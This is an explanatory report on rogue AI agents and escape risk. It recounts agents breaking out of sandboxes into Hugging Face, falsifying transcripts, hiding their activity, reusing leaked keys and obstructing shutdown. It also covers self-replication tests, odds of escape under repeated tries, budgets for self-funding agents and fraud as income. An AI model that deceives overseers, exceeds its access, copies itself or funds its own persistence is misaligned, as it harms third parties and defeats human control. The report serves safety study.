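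The partial score for changing directives is the most debatable. OpenAI had given each agent one task, but hundreds of them ended up working on a shared project that another agent had organised, and some put the project ahead of their task. This changed what they were working towards, but the project was still about passing the same test, so they fell well short of choosing a new purpose for themselves.

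The worrying evidence on resisting shutdown is that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, about 7%, contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while something else happened. All the examples METR found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automatic scoring rather than people. But people would use the same records to find out what an agent had done, and METR could not rule out subtler falsification that it had missed.

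The low score for self-improvement also needs a qualification. The agents did not retrain themselves, but OpenAI unintentionally trained the research model to get better at breaking rules. That training was under way while earlier agents were misusing the server, and training rewards whatever gets a good result. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to read the original, copied it and earned the reward. OpenAI also found that the model probed systems it was supposed to leave alone more often as one training run went on.

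Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes between breaking out, breaking in and full escape. The July agents broke out when they got from their sandboxes to the internet, and broke in when they entered Hugging Face's systems. They did not fully escape, which would have required the models to run somewhere OpenAI could not reach.

### The other break-outs of 2026

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases since April in which Claude models had got into other companies' systems. The Office of Rep. Lieu, in a piece arguing for a kill switch law, points out that these models did not have to break out of anything, because an outside contractor had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. According to the security firm CultureAI, Meta's case also began with a contractor's mistake. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, which used Anthropic's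 Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the fake identities were meant to win approval for malicious code in a public software project. Techdirt recounts that when somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent behind it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that OpenAI announced another case of its models hacking companies at about the same time. On the German wiki, thousands of agents had been trading answers to a timed test, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding more such meeting places. These reports all concern intrusion, deception or unapproved communication, and none describes an agent copying its weights or looking for outside compute to run on.

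### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Others have made complaints similar to Techdirt's, which was that "rogue" makes software sound like a person. Fortune (2026) quotes a commentator who said Anthropic's agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That may be a fair description of those agents, which had instructions to attack and a connection that should not have been there. It doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack. The ExploitGym instructions required each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, but the agents put great effort into getting round that rule.

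*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026), an essay written with Nobel Suhendra for the magazine Noema, makes a more ambitious objection. It argues that the usual picture of rogue AI contradicts itself, because it imagines a machine intelligent enough to overpower people yet unable to see when carrying out an order literally has become absurd. A truly general intelligence, on this view, would step back and question the order. The essay describes language models as "plot extenders", which continue whatever story they find themselves in, and argues that incidents like the one in July show the limits of their intelligence.

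The evidence partly supports this. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive an imaginary examiner when they already had the answers, and joining in seems to have become more normal as more of them did it. OpenAI's later experiments also suggest that the behaviour depended heavily on the setting. When it ran similar tests with the instructions and supporting software that customers get, the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. But some agents questioned in writing what they were doing, and a few stopped. Most of those that raised the question carried on, which seems no more reassuring than if they had failed to notice the problem.

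The dispute also matters less for control than for blame. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, CNAS (2026) described the attack as a sign that AI systems can do serious harm "against their operators' intent", which can be true whether or not the agents had intentions of their own. In either case, Hugging Face had to replace its credentials and OpenAI had to find and stop the models.

Motive still matters, because cheating on a test should end when the test does. This limit was weaker in July than it looks, because the project did not depend on any one agent. The work could continue after an agent stopped, even if no agent cared about its own survival. The agent that started the message board handed its work to a successor before its budget ran out. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator control.

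## Tests of whether a model can copy itself

The agents that broke into Hugging Face never moved their weights, and the incident doesn't show whether they could have. Researchers test that ability separately. *Self-replication* means that a model copies its weights and supporting software to another computer and runs there. Outside a laboratory, an agent would have to obtain its weights, find a machine to run on, set up a working copy there, and keep the copy running after people started looking for it.

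Testers turn these four stages into tasks that an agent either passes or fails. They run the tasks on isolated machines, with imitation payment companies and cloud providers. Other experiments let an agent attempt the whole process, from the first machine to a working copy on the next. Testers can't assume this isolation will hold. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests because agents with internet access had acted against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing could resume by October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

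### Whole runs in 2026

In the newest experiments, dated 12 October, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether AI could spread across cheap household devices. Their paper is *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They made eight cloud machines imitate Android devices and put an AI worm, a program that copies itself to other computers without anyone directing it, on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. In the fifth it reached seven, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report. No other open-weight model in the test completed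 every step.

However, GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. The imitation devices were too small to hold it, so it ran on a separate server and directed the copying of a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights). Cutting off the server would probably have ended the outbreak. The devices also accepted connections without a login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on what would happen with real devices. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists both among the limits the researchers state themselves.

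The researchers also ran tests on real hardware. Fifteen off-brand TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, together ran a model with 26 billion parameters, but the researchers themselves had to divide it among the boxes. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

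Zhou and Freeman conclude that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already manage many of the steps but make mistakes when they have to carry them out in sequence. If small models keep improving at their past rate, one should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate, and they expect that a population of such copies would take days to double. "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," they write, as quoted in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). Saxton tried a much smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, on a cheap home computer. The model had a list of three devices it was allowed to control, but it tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist.

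Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic's testing software had launched the agents, that the agents had orders to spread, and that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". This is a fair response to anyone who took the headline to mean that AI was loose in people's televisions, but orders to spread are not a flaw in a test of whether agents can spread. The missing login and the separate server are more serious gaps, since a real worm would have to do without both.

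Five months earlier, the research group Palisade had published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), whose experiment included the break-in. The researchers told each agent to get into a server with a planted security flaw, copy a complete model onto it and start the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a request.

| Model | Runs | Refused | Working copy, among runs without a refusal |
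|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 33% |

Opus 4.6 was released only nine months after Opus 4. The Claude and GPT models are closed, so they had no access to their own weights and copied Qwen's instead. If an agent escaped this way, the copy would be a different and probably weaker model. The Qwen models did copy themselves, and some of the copies then broke into another server and made a further copy.

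One run used Qwen3.6-27B on four rented machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. After one initial instruction, the model copied itself from each machine to the next in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without further human help. The researchers then stopped the run. They had made the task easy in some respects, since each machine already had directions to the next, and each target had one simple flaw and no defences.

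A third study used a larger and more varied network. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that plans a separate attack on each machine and runs open-weight models on the machines it captures. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in fifteen seven-day experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines on average and reached as many as seven generations. It also exploited three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training ended, so it wasn't just repeating what it had memorised. Guan and colleagues had deliberately made the network vulnerable and did not try to make the worm hard to detect.

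Outside experts gave the likelihood of detection as their main reason for calm about the Palisade result. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, they point out that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would attract attention. This objection is strong for the largest models but weaker for small ones, because a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 4 gigabytes, roughly the size of a film. Some of Palisade's agents also downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face unprompted, and a defender who watched only for large transfers between a company's own machines would miss these downloads.

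### RepliBench and the earlier experiments

*RepliBench*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, tests the stages separately, using 20 families of tasks. The institute's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. The institute first tested seven leading models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, or on nine if only the hardest versions count.

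The score makes the result sound closer to success than it was, because it is a "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds about 7% of the time has an even chance of at least one success in ten. That rate may be good enough for an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but not for one whose first failure sets off an alarm.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later figures for 11 of the 20 task families. In early 2023 the best model succeeded on them less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The report also gives the best score for each stage in the third quarter of 2025.

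| Stage | An example of a task | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain weights | Copy a model's weights to another server past security measures | 80% |
| Obtain compute | Open an account with a cloud company | 84% |
| Replicate onto compute | Set up copies that can set up further copies | 46% |
| Persist | Build a system for directing a network of machines | 70% |

The Palisade runs also suggest that setting up the copy was the hardest stage. The larger Qwen model gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, but the helper agent it started for the copying found the model's files in only 26%. An older Qwen model with 35 billion parameters took control in 36% of its runs and never produced a working copy. Its successor, the same size, produced one in 13%. More runs failed at finding files and installing software than at hacking. Better security does not keep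 those tasks difficult, and ordinary progress in programming will probably make them easier.

In the first round, every model failed the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching fake ID that could fool a simple version of a bank's checks. The institute expected this to change soon as image generators improved. Some failures had little to do with ability, as when models claimed to have finished tasks they had not begun, or noticed that the setting was simulated and refused to continue. A low score can therefore understate what a model could do if it tried.

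The institute uses RepliBench mainly to rule out danger, because a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate. It does not conclude that a model which passes them all could replicate, since the tasks are simplified and an agent outside the laboratory would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. In the trends report, the institute judged that models were unlikely to manage this in real conditions. The complete runs of 2026 test the full sequence, which RepliBench does not, but they don't include defenders who try to stop the model. *SOCK* (2025), a later benchmark with five tasks, combines the results into a single self-replication score, which makes models easier to compare but hides the stage at which each one fails.

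Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that two open-weight models could copy themselves. In the group's 2025 work, as Air and colleagues summarise it, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70% of the time. The usual criticism is that the researchers gave the models the files and tools they needed. The agents also had direct access to the target machine, so they did not have to break in. The Palisade experiment addresses part of this criticism, but its agents still started on a machine that held the weights they were to copy. That is realistic for an open-weight model. For a closed model, stealing the weights from its developer may be the hardest step, and none of these end-to-end runs tested it.

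### From four stages to one escape

The institute's stage scores allow a rough calculation of how likely a whole run would be. Suppose that one agent had an 80% chance of obtaining weights, 84% of obtaining compute, 46% of setting up a copy and 70% of keeping it running. If the stages are independent, the chance of passing all four is

0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70 ≈ 0.216

or about 22%. This is an illustration and not an estimate for any real model. The four scores may belong to different models, and each is an average over several tasks, which is not the same thing as the chance of getting through a stage.

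Repeated attempts make success much more likely. The chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.216)ⁿ, which is 70% for five attempts and 91% for ten. The result is the same whether one agent tries ten times or ten agents try once each. If real-world defences cut the success rate at every stage to 20%, a single attempt would succeed about once in 600 times, but a thousand attempts would give an 80% chance of at least one success.

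An agent could do even better by repeating only the stage that failed. Two tries at each stage would raise the original 22% chance of success to 60%, compared with 39% for two attempts from the beginning. Agents that share what they find can divide the work this way, as the agents on OpenAI's message board did when one posted credentials for the others to use.

All of this assumes that the stages are independent, which is probably false. As with the seven capabilities in the CNAS report, a model that is good at one stage is likely to be good at the others. In the extreme case, every attempt that passed the hardest stage would also pass the rest, and the chance of completing a whole run would be 46%. The chance could also be zero, if the attempts that passed one stage always failed another.

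Attempts can also depend on each other. If there is a 50% chance that a company has a defence that stops every attempt, even a thousand attempts can't raise the agent's overall chance of success above 50%. Early failures may also alert the defenders and make later attempts harder. But agents can learn from failure. When small models in Zhou and Freeman's experiment left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether anyone is watching, and in most of these tests nobody was trying to stop the agent.

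A model that copies itself once may still fail to keep spreading. In Palisade's tests of the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for a copy of that copy and 6% at the next step. At those later rates, a copy would need an average of 11 to 17 attempts to produce a successor. It would have to find that many targets as easy as those in the tests before somebody removed it, and its successor would have to do the same. With only one attempt at each step, all three steps would succeed about once in a thousand times. The run across four countries, which used a different model, shows that such a chain can happen, but not how often.

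### Ability and inclination

Every full run described above began with an instruction to spread, so these runs test whether a model can copy itself when someone wants it to. There is much less evidence about whether a model would try without being asked. Even a perfect score on RepliBench would not show that a model had any inclination to escape.

In tests of inclination, researchers give the agent some other job and watch whether it copies itself anyway. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure. They also cite Meinke and colleagues (2024), who found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when they learned that their operators planned to replace them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a newer test, in which an automated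 process reclaims resources by repeatedly shrinking the services the agent is running.

Copying in such tests is hard to interpret. A competent engineer would start extra copies of an overloaded service, and an agent in charge of an AI service may copy a model for the same reason. A better test would give the agent an easy way to do its job without copying itself, and see whether it made copies anyway.

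Conflicting goals are another possible explanation. Anthropic had three instances of the same Claude model work on one piece of software from separate machines, with competing objectives. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that the agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another. The malware copied code, not the model's weights, so the agents were not reproducing themselves. The result is still worrying because no one had asked for self-replicating software. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that some models have also obstructed their own shutdown in tests. Conflicting instructions to finish a task and to allow the shutdown may explain this.

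When the institute introduced RepliBench, it suggested that the main barrier to escape might be models' lack of ability rather than lack of intent. Its later *Frontier AI Trends Report* found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Both could be true if models rarely encounter a situation that gives them a reason to escape. METR went further in May 2026, according to Wiblin, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast. It concluded that models had the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments inside AI companies. Such a deployment requires much less than an escape, because the weights and compute are already inside the company.

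GPT-5.4 refused more than half of Palisade's runs, while Opus 4.6 refused a tenth. These figures measure how readily each model agrees to break into a server when a person asks, not whether it would try to escape unprompted, and the wording of the request may affect them. Refusals offer little protection in open-weight models because, the institute finds, basic techniques can remove them cheaply.

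A model's inclination to copy itself matters most if the danger is an agent that leaves by itself. If someone releases an agent on purpose, only its ability matters. Air and colleagues trace how AI companies have nevertheless given tests of that ability less weight in their own rules. Anthropic's safety policy at first made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards, then downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024, and in 2026 dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so a high score no longer holds up a release.

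## Whether an agent could pay for its own computing

A copy of an agent that reaches a new machine has to keep running there, and somebody has to pay for that machine. An agent on stolen compute runs only until the owner notices, but one with an income could rent a machine like any other customer, and the company renting it out would have no obvious reason to turn it off. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper by Qu and colleagues, is about agents that pay for their own computing.

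The paper names four properties of such an agent: operational independence (it works without supervision), resource autonomy (it finds the money to keep going without a fixed human sponsor), persistence (it moves or copies itself so that no single party can easily shut it down) and adaptive capability (it adapts as conditions change).

The paper proposes three mechanisms to produce these properties. The agent earns money, for example by selling digital labour. It spends some of the money on new machines and starts copies of itself on them, so that it keeps running if it loses any one host. It also revises its own strategies, tools or code when a market or a website's rules change.

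Qu and colleagues expect agents to become independent in stages. At Level 1 an agent depends on a human sponsor, as nearly all agents do today. At Level 2 it covers its own costs, but one hosting company can still turn it off. At Level 3 it has copies on other machines, and at Level 4 it also adapts reliably.

The paper covers only agents that keep the top-level objective their developer gave them, though that objective can be long-term survival. Under the CNAS definition, changing its directives is one of two conditions an agent must meet to be minimally sovereign, so an agent could reach Level 4 in the paper without meeting that definition.

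### The survival condition

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected income over some period, such as a month, at least covers its costs. Qu and colleagues write this as an inequality, which in words is

expected income ≥ inference + tools + hosting and storage + transaction fees + retries

Inference means running the model. Retries are the cost of failed attempts, which an agent pays for whether or not a customer pays it.

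Averages hide bad months, and an agent that can't pay this month's rent loses its machine even if next month looks good. Two ordinary business measures help here:

runway = cash ÷ monthly loss

growth = monthly surplus ÷ cost of one more copy

Runway is the number of months an agent can survive while it loses money. Growth is the number of new copies it can afford each month, which can be compared directly with the rate at which people find and remove copies. Under the paper's criterion, a population lasts if new copies start up faster than people take old ones down. An agent that exactly breaks even will therefore fail eventually, because somebody will turn it off and it will have no savings to pay for a replacement.

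### A monthly budget

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a suitable model to budget for. Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face on 5 November 2026 for anyone to run, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). In Kimi's published figures, it scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

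The model is also very large. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only about 104 billion of them at each step, which reduces processing, but all of them still have to be in memory. At the usual precision, the file is 5.6 terabytes. Compressing each parameter to four bits reduces it to about 1.4 terabytes, still far more than a home computer's memory can hold.

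The table shows three ways to rent enough memory on Nvidia chips. It uses the hourly prices for 28 November in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) and a month of 730 hours. The memory above 1.4 terabytes is room for the model's work in progress.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips | Total memory | Price per chip-hour | Monthly rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
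| B300 | 288 GB | 8 | 2.3 TB | $10.85 | $63,400 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 2.3 TB | $6.88 | $80,400 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 24 | 1.9 TB | $2.95 | $51,700 |

The H100s are cheapest, but 24 of them fill three servers, which need a very fast connection to each other. One server with eight B300s would be easier to rent and run. Storage, a small machine for the agent's own software, fees and paid tools might add $1,600 a month. This figure is a guess, but doubling it would raise the total by less than 3%.

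The agent then needs about $65,000 a month, or $780,000 a year, to break even. If it has $200,000 in the bank and no income, its money lasts just over three months. If it earns $25,000 a month, it loses $40,000 a month and the money lasts five months.

To make one copy of itself in a year, an agent must earn enough to cover its own bills and fund the copy. Starting a copy on rented hardware costs little, but the copy needs money for its bills until it finds customers. If the parent covers three months of bills, the copy costs $195,000. To save that in a year, the parent needs a surplus of $16,250 a month, which means an income of about $81,000 a month, 25% above its costs. In a large population that pooled its savings, a surplus of about $11,600 a month per copy would be enough to double the population in a year, because copies started early in the year would help pay for later ones. If the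 new copy never found customers, the parent would have to earn $130,000 a month to keep both running.

A "copy" here means one installation of the model. A server of this size can work on many jobs at once, so the budget is closer to that of a small firm than a single worker. The agent would also have no control over its largest cost. In the last week of November the price of an H200 rose 14.7%, which would have added about $10,300 to the monthly rent for sixteen of them. Prices can also fall, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of advanced chips. But an agent with little money in reserve might run out before prices fell.

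The agent might also pay more than the market price. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A customer with no credit history and nobody to sign a long contract would probably pay about the advertised price.

### Buying answers from a supplier

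An agent can send each question to a company that runs a model and pay for the answer, instead of running a model itself. Most agents already work this way. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026).

An agent that writes 50 tokens a second without a break and reads ten for every one it writes would write about 131 million tokens and read 1.3 billion in a month. Buying those tokens from a provider would cost about $3,900. Renting the B300 server makes sense only with enough work for about sixteen such agents running day and night, so an agent that starts with one customer should buy tokens instead.

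Cheaper models reduce the bill much further. Huxiu compares the combined price of a million tokens read and a million written. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $12, while recent "Flash" models from DeepSeek and MiniMax, two other Chinese companies, cost $0.75 at off-peak times. If the same ratio held, the agent above would pay about $250 a month.

A middle option is to rent a single chip and run a smaller open-weight model on it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on one H100, which costs about $2,150 a month at the late November price. In September 2026, Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* put the cost of running this model on an H100 at $0.64 per million output tokens, at a realistic level of use. On the older A100, the cost was $0.29. A control that affected only the newest chips would therefore miss an agent that could manage with a smaller model.

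| How the agent gets its answers | Approximate monthly bill | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on eight B300s | $65,000 | The owner of the machines |
| Buys answers from Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,900 | The supplier, or whoever hosts the agent's software |
| Runs gpt-oss-120b on one H100 | $2,150 | The owner of the machine |
| Buys answers from a Flash model | $250 | The supplier, or whoever hosts the agent's software |

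An agent that buys answers gives its supplier a kill switch, but how much that matters depends on the model. The developer of a closed model can cut an agent off from it everywhere, whereas anyone with the hardware can supply an open-weight model. Ornn found 18 to 22 companies offering each of several popular open-weight models, with the most expensive charging 1.8 to 5.6 times as much as the cheapest for output. If one supplier bans an agent that uses such a model, the agent may only have to pay a higher price elsewhere. To cut it off completely, every supplier would have to recognise and refuse it, whatever name it used.

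The cost gap between renting and buying can also change quickly. Token prices and chip rental prices moved in opposite directions during 2026, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026).

### What agents can earn

The best measure of an agent's earning power is the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance jobs in fields such as design, architecture, animation and data analysis. People judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's work on the same brief. When the index came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

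Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* covers 240 projects worth a little over $140,000 in total. That is about $583 each, for work that takes a professional 25 hours on average. An agent's expected income per attempt is roughly the average price multiplied by its success rate, if clients pay in full for acceptable work and nothing for the rest.

| Model | Success rate | Expected income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
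|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $36 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $49 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $92 | $150 |

The testers set the limits high enough for most attempts to finish without reaching them, so average spending was lower and some of these agents may have made a small profit. To make a profit, Fable 5 would need to spend less than $92 on an average attempt. The calculation also assumes that the agents succeed about as often on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. The Center for AI Safety's results give this some support, since success did not fall as jobs took a professional longer.

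At the original 2.5%, an attempt was worth about $15. Income per attempt has since risen about sixfold, and another doubling would bring Fable 5's income above its spending limit. On these figures, agents in mid-2026 were close to covering the cost of their answers, but not the cost of finding clients.

To pay for the Kimi server, an agent would have to complete about 111 average projects a month. At Fable 5's success rate, that would take roughly 700 attempts and leave about 590 clients dissatisfied. A human freelancer with that record would soon lose their account.

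An agent could take only the jobs it does well. Qu and colleagues answer the objection that agents will never cover their costs by pointing out that a few narrow, profitable tasks would be enough, and that an agent doesn't have to make a profit all the time. At a 50% success rate, an average attempt would be worth $292.

But the agent has to know which jobs it does well, and current models are poor judges of their own work. The testers' automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. In one architecture job, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. Catching this required opening the 3D file. The problem is smaller where a program can check the result, as in much coding work, so an agent that needed money might do best to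 look for work there.

The index also leaves out much of a freelancer's work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the index's tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole profession. An agent in the index never has to win a client, clarify a vague brief or chase an unpaid invoice. It can still lose access to its model, though. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the US government restricted access to Fable 5 when the testers had results for only 218 of the 240 projects. An agent that relied on that model to earn money would have lost its income the same day.

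There is much less evidence of agents earning money in the open. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn user who claimed to have built an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts it had written and earned about $200 in a week, or around ten cents a post. At that rate it would earn about $870 a month, enough to cover the Flash model's bill but not that of any of the other three models in the table. A single good week is weak evidence that readers, advertisers and the website would put up with it for a year.

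Qu and colleagues seem to have changed their minds about this evidence. In the first version of the paper, dated 16 March, they cited the Remote Labor Index and said that agents could already earn enough to cover their costs for a range of tasks. In the revised version, dated 13 April, they cite the same index, then at 2.5%, as a sign that agents struggle to produce economic value consistently. The newer scores support a view between these two.

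The list of barriers also changed. The revised paper names four: weak evidence of earnings in realistic work, a lack of tests that count both income and costs, small errors that build up over long jobs, and self-modification that breaks things that used to work. It adds that larger models alone won't remove them. The March version gave more attention to barriers created by other people, such as websites that ban automated accounts and ask for proof of identity, and strangers who can plant instructions in what an agent reads to make it hand over its money. Planted instructions seem especially dangerous for an agent nobody owns, because it has no bank or employer to cover the loss.

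Spending the money is easier to automate than earning it. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes server software that rents its own hosting and starts new servers, following economic settings that each server inherits from the one before. Once such a program has customers, it can use their payments to rent more servers without human help. Its developers tested the software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a market for rented servers, so the tests can't show whether it would attract real customers.

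An agent that succeeded and copied itself could also drive down the price of its work, because the copies would have the same skills and compete for the same jobs. The first could pick the best-paid work, and later ones would have to take what was left or charge less. The $583 average is what clients paid for human work, and it would probably fall if thousands of agents offered to work for slightly more than their computing bill.

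A developer might also take a share of the profits. Qu and colleagues expect agents that pay their developers to appear before fully independent ones, because someone has to want to build them. If the developer took half the surplus, growth would halve.

### Fraud as income

An agent that tries to maximise income may find that illegal work pays better than legal work, even if nobody designed it for crime. Qu and colleagues consider this the main security concern. They think good alignment would make it less likely but could not rule it out.

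Fraud raises an agent's income, but it also raises the chance that the agent will be removed, because victims report their losses, payment companies freeze accounts, and investigators start looking for a machine that nobody would otherwise have noticed. The growth formula makes it possible to compare the two effects.

The Kimi agent with a surplus of $16,250 a month can afford 0.083 new copies a month, since each copy costs $195,000. If people remove 3% of such agents each month, the population grows by about 5% a month. If fraud tripled the surplus, each agent could afford 0.25 copies a month, but if 30% of the agents also disappeared each month, the population would shrink by about 5% a month.

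The result is different for agents that are cheap to run. Three months' bills for the agent that uses a Flash model come to about $750, so a surplus of $500 a month would pay for two-thirds of a copy every month. Its population would survive unless people removed more than two-thirds of the copies each month. Crime that is too risky for an agent with a $65,000 bill could still pay for one with a $250 bill. Removing agents one at a time therefore works best when each is expensive to replace. These numbers are invented to show how the formula works, but the difference between expensive and cheap agents doesn't depend on the exact values.

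### Rogue replication since 2024

METR analysed the threat of "rogue replication" in 2024, when it mostly concerned future models. In 2025 it still looked some way off. GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that took a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), drawing on METR's work, put the threshold for autonomous replication at tasks lasting weeks. Since then, models have copied themselves through chains of test machines, the best score on freelance work has risen sixfold, and Moonshot has released an open-weight model that comes close to leading closed ones in coding.

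Computing bills still limit how large a population of self-funding agents could become. A thousand installations of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need 8,000 B300 chips and cost $780 million a year. A thousand agents running gpt-oss-120b on one H100 each would cost about $26 million a year, and a thousand buying their answers from a Flash model would cost about $3 million. So an early population would probably consist mostly of weaker models. The cheapest agents would depend on commercial suppliers, which could still cut off any they could tell apart from other customers.

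## Spore.fun and agents hosted on blockchains

Companies that sell computing or hold money can cut off most self-funding agents. Some developers have tried to prevent this by building agents that hold their own cryptocurrency and spend it on machines anyone can rent without an account. The best-documented attempt is Spore.fun. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a marketplace for rented computing, launched it on 25 December 2024 and called it a "Hunger Games for AI agents".

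The agents' money was on Solana, a blockchain. A blockchain is a public record of payments that many separate computers keep and check, so no bank has to run it.

### Agents that lived on meme coins

Each agent was a language model with a memory, a wallet and an account on the social network X. When it started, it issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly in the hope that its price will rise, and posted on X to attract buyers. The proceeds paid for its computing. If the coin's valuation reached $500,000, the software copied the agent's settings, such as how often it posted, changed some of them at random, and started a new agent with its own wallet and coin. An agent that missed the threshold had to transfer its money to a common fund and delete itself after a set time, for example 14 days.

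*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) gives a slightly different rule, under which an agent died when its valuation fell too low and its parent got the money. It adds that people who held the parent's coin voted on what the child should be like. That seems inconsistent with the project's motto, "AI must be created only by AI".

Valuation here means the latest price of one coin multiplied by the total number of coins. With a billion coins, an agent would reach $500,000 when one coin sold for a twentieth of a cent, even if nobody would buy a large share of them at that price. An agent could therefore qualify to reproduce with far less than $500,000 to spend. Its buyers were betting that somebody else would pay more for the coins, rather than paying the agent for work, so its income depended on attention.

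Spore.fun also interested researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour in software. Earlier simulated worlds such as Tierra and Avida produced new kinds of digital organism for a while and then stopped. In Spore.fun, real traders decided which agents survived, and *Conversable Complexity* (2026) singles out this feature as important.

### Thirteen descendants

In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for its first few months. They collected 17,214 posts that the original agent made between January and April 2025, all but 946 of them replies to other accounts. They also traced payments on Solana and held two one-hour interviews with the developers.

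The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, and six grandchildren. The next generation had four agents and the last had one, for a total of 13 descendants. All of them had stopped by May 2025. The original was still running, and on 18 May its wallet held about $114,000 and its coin had a total market value of $1.1 million.

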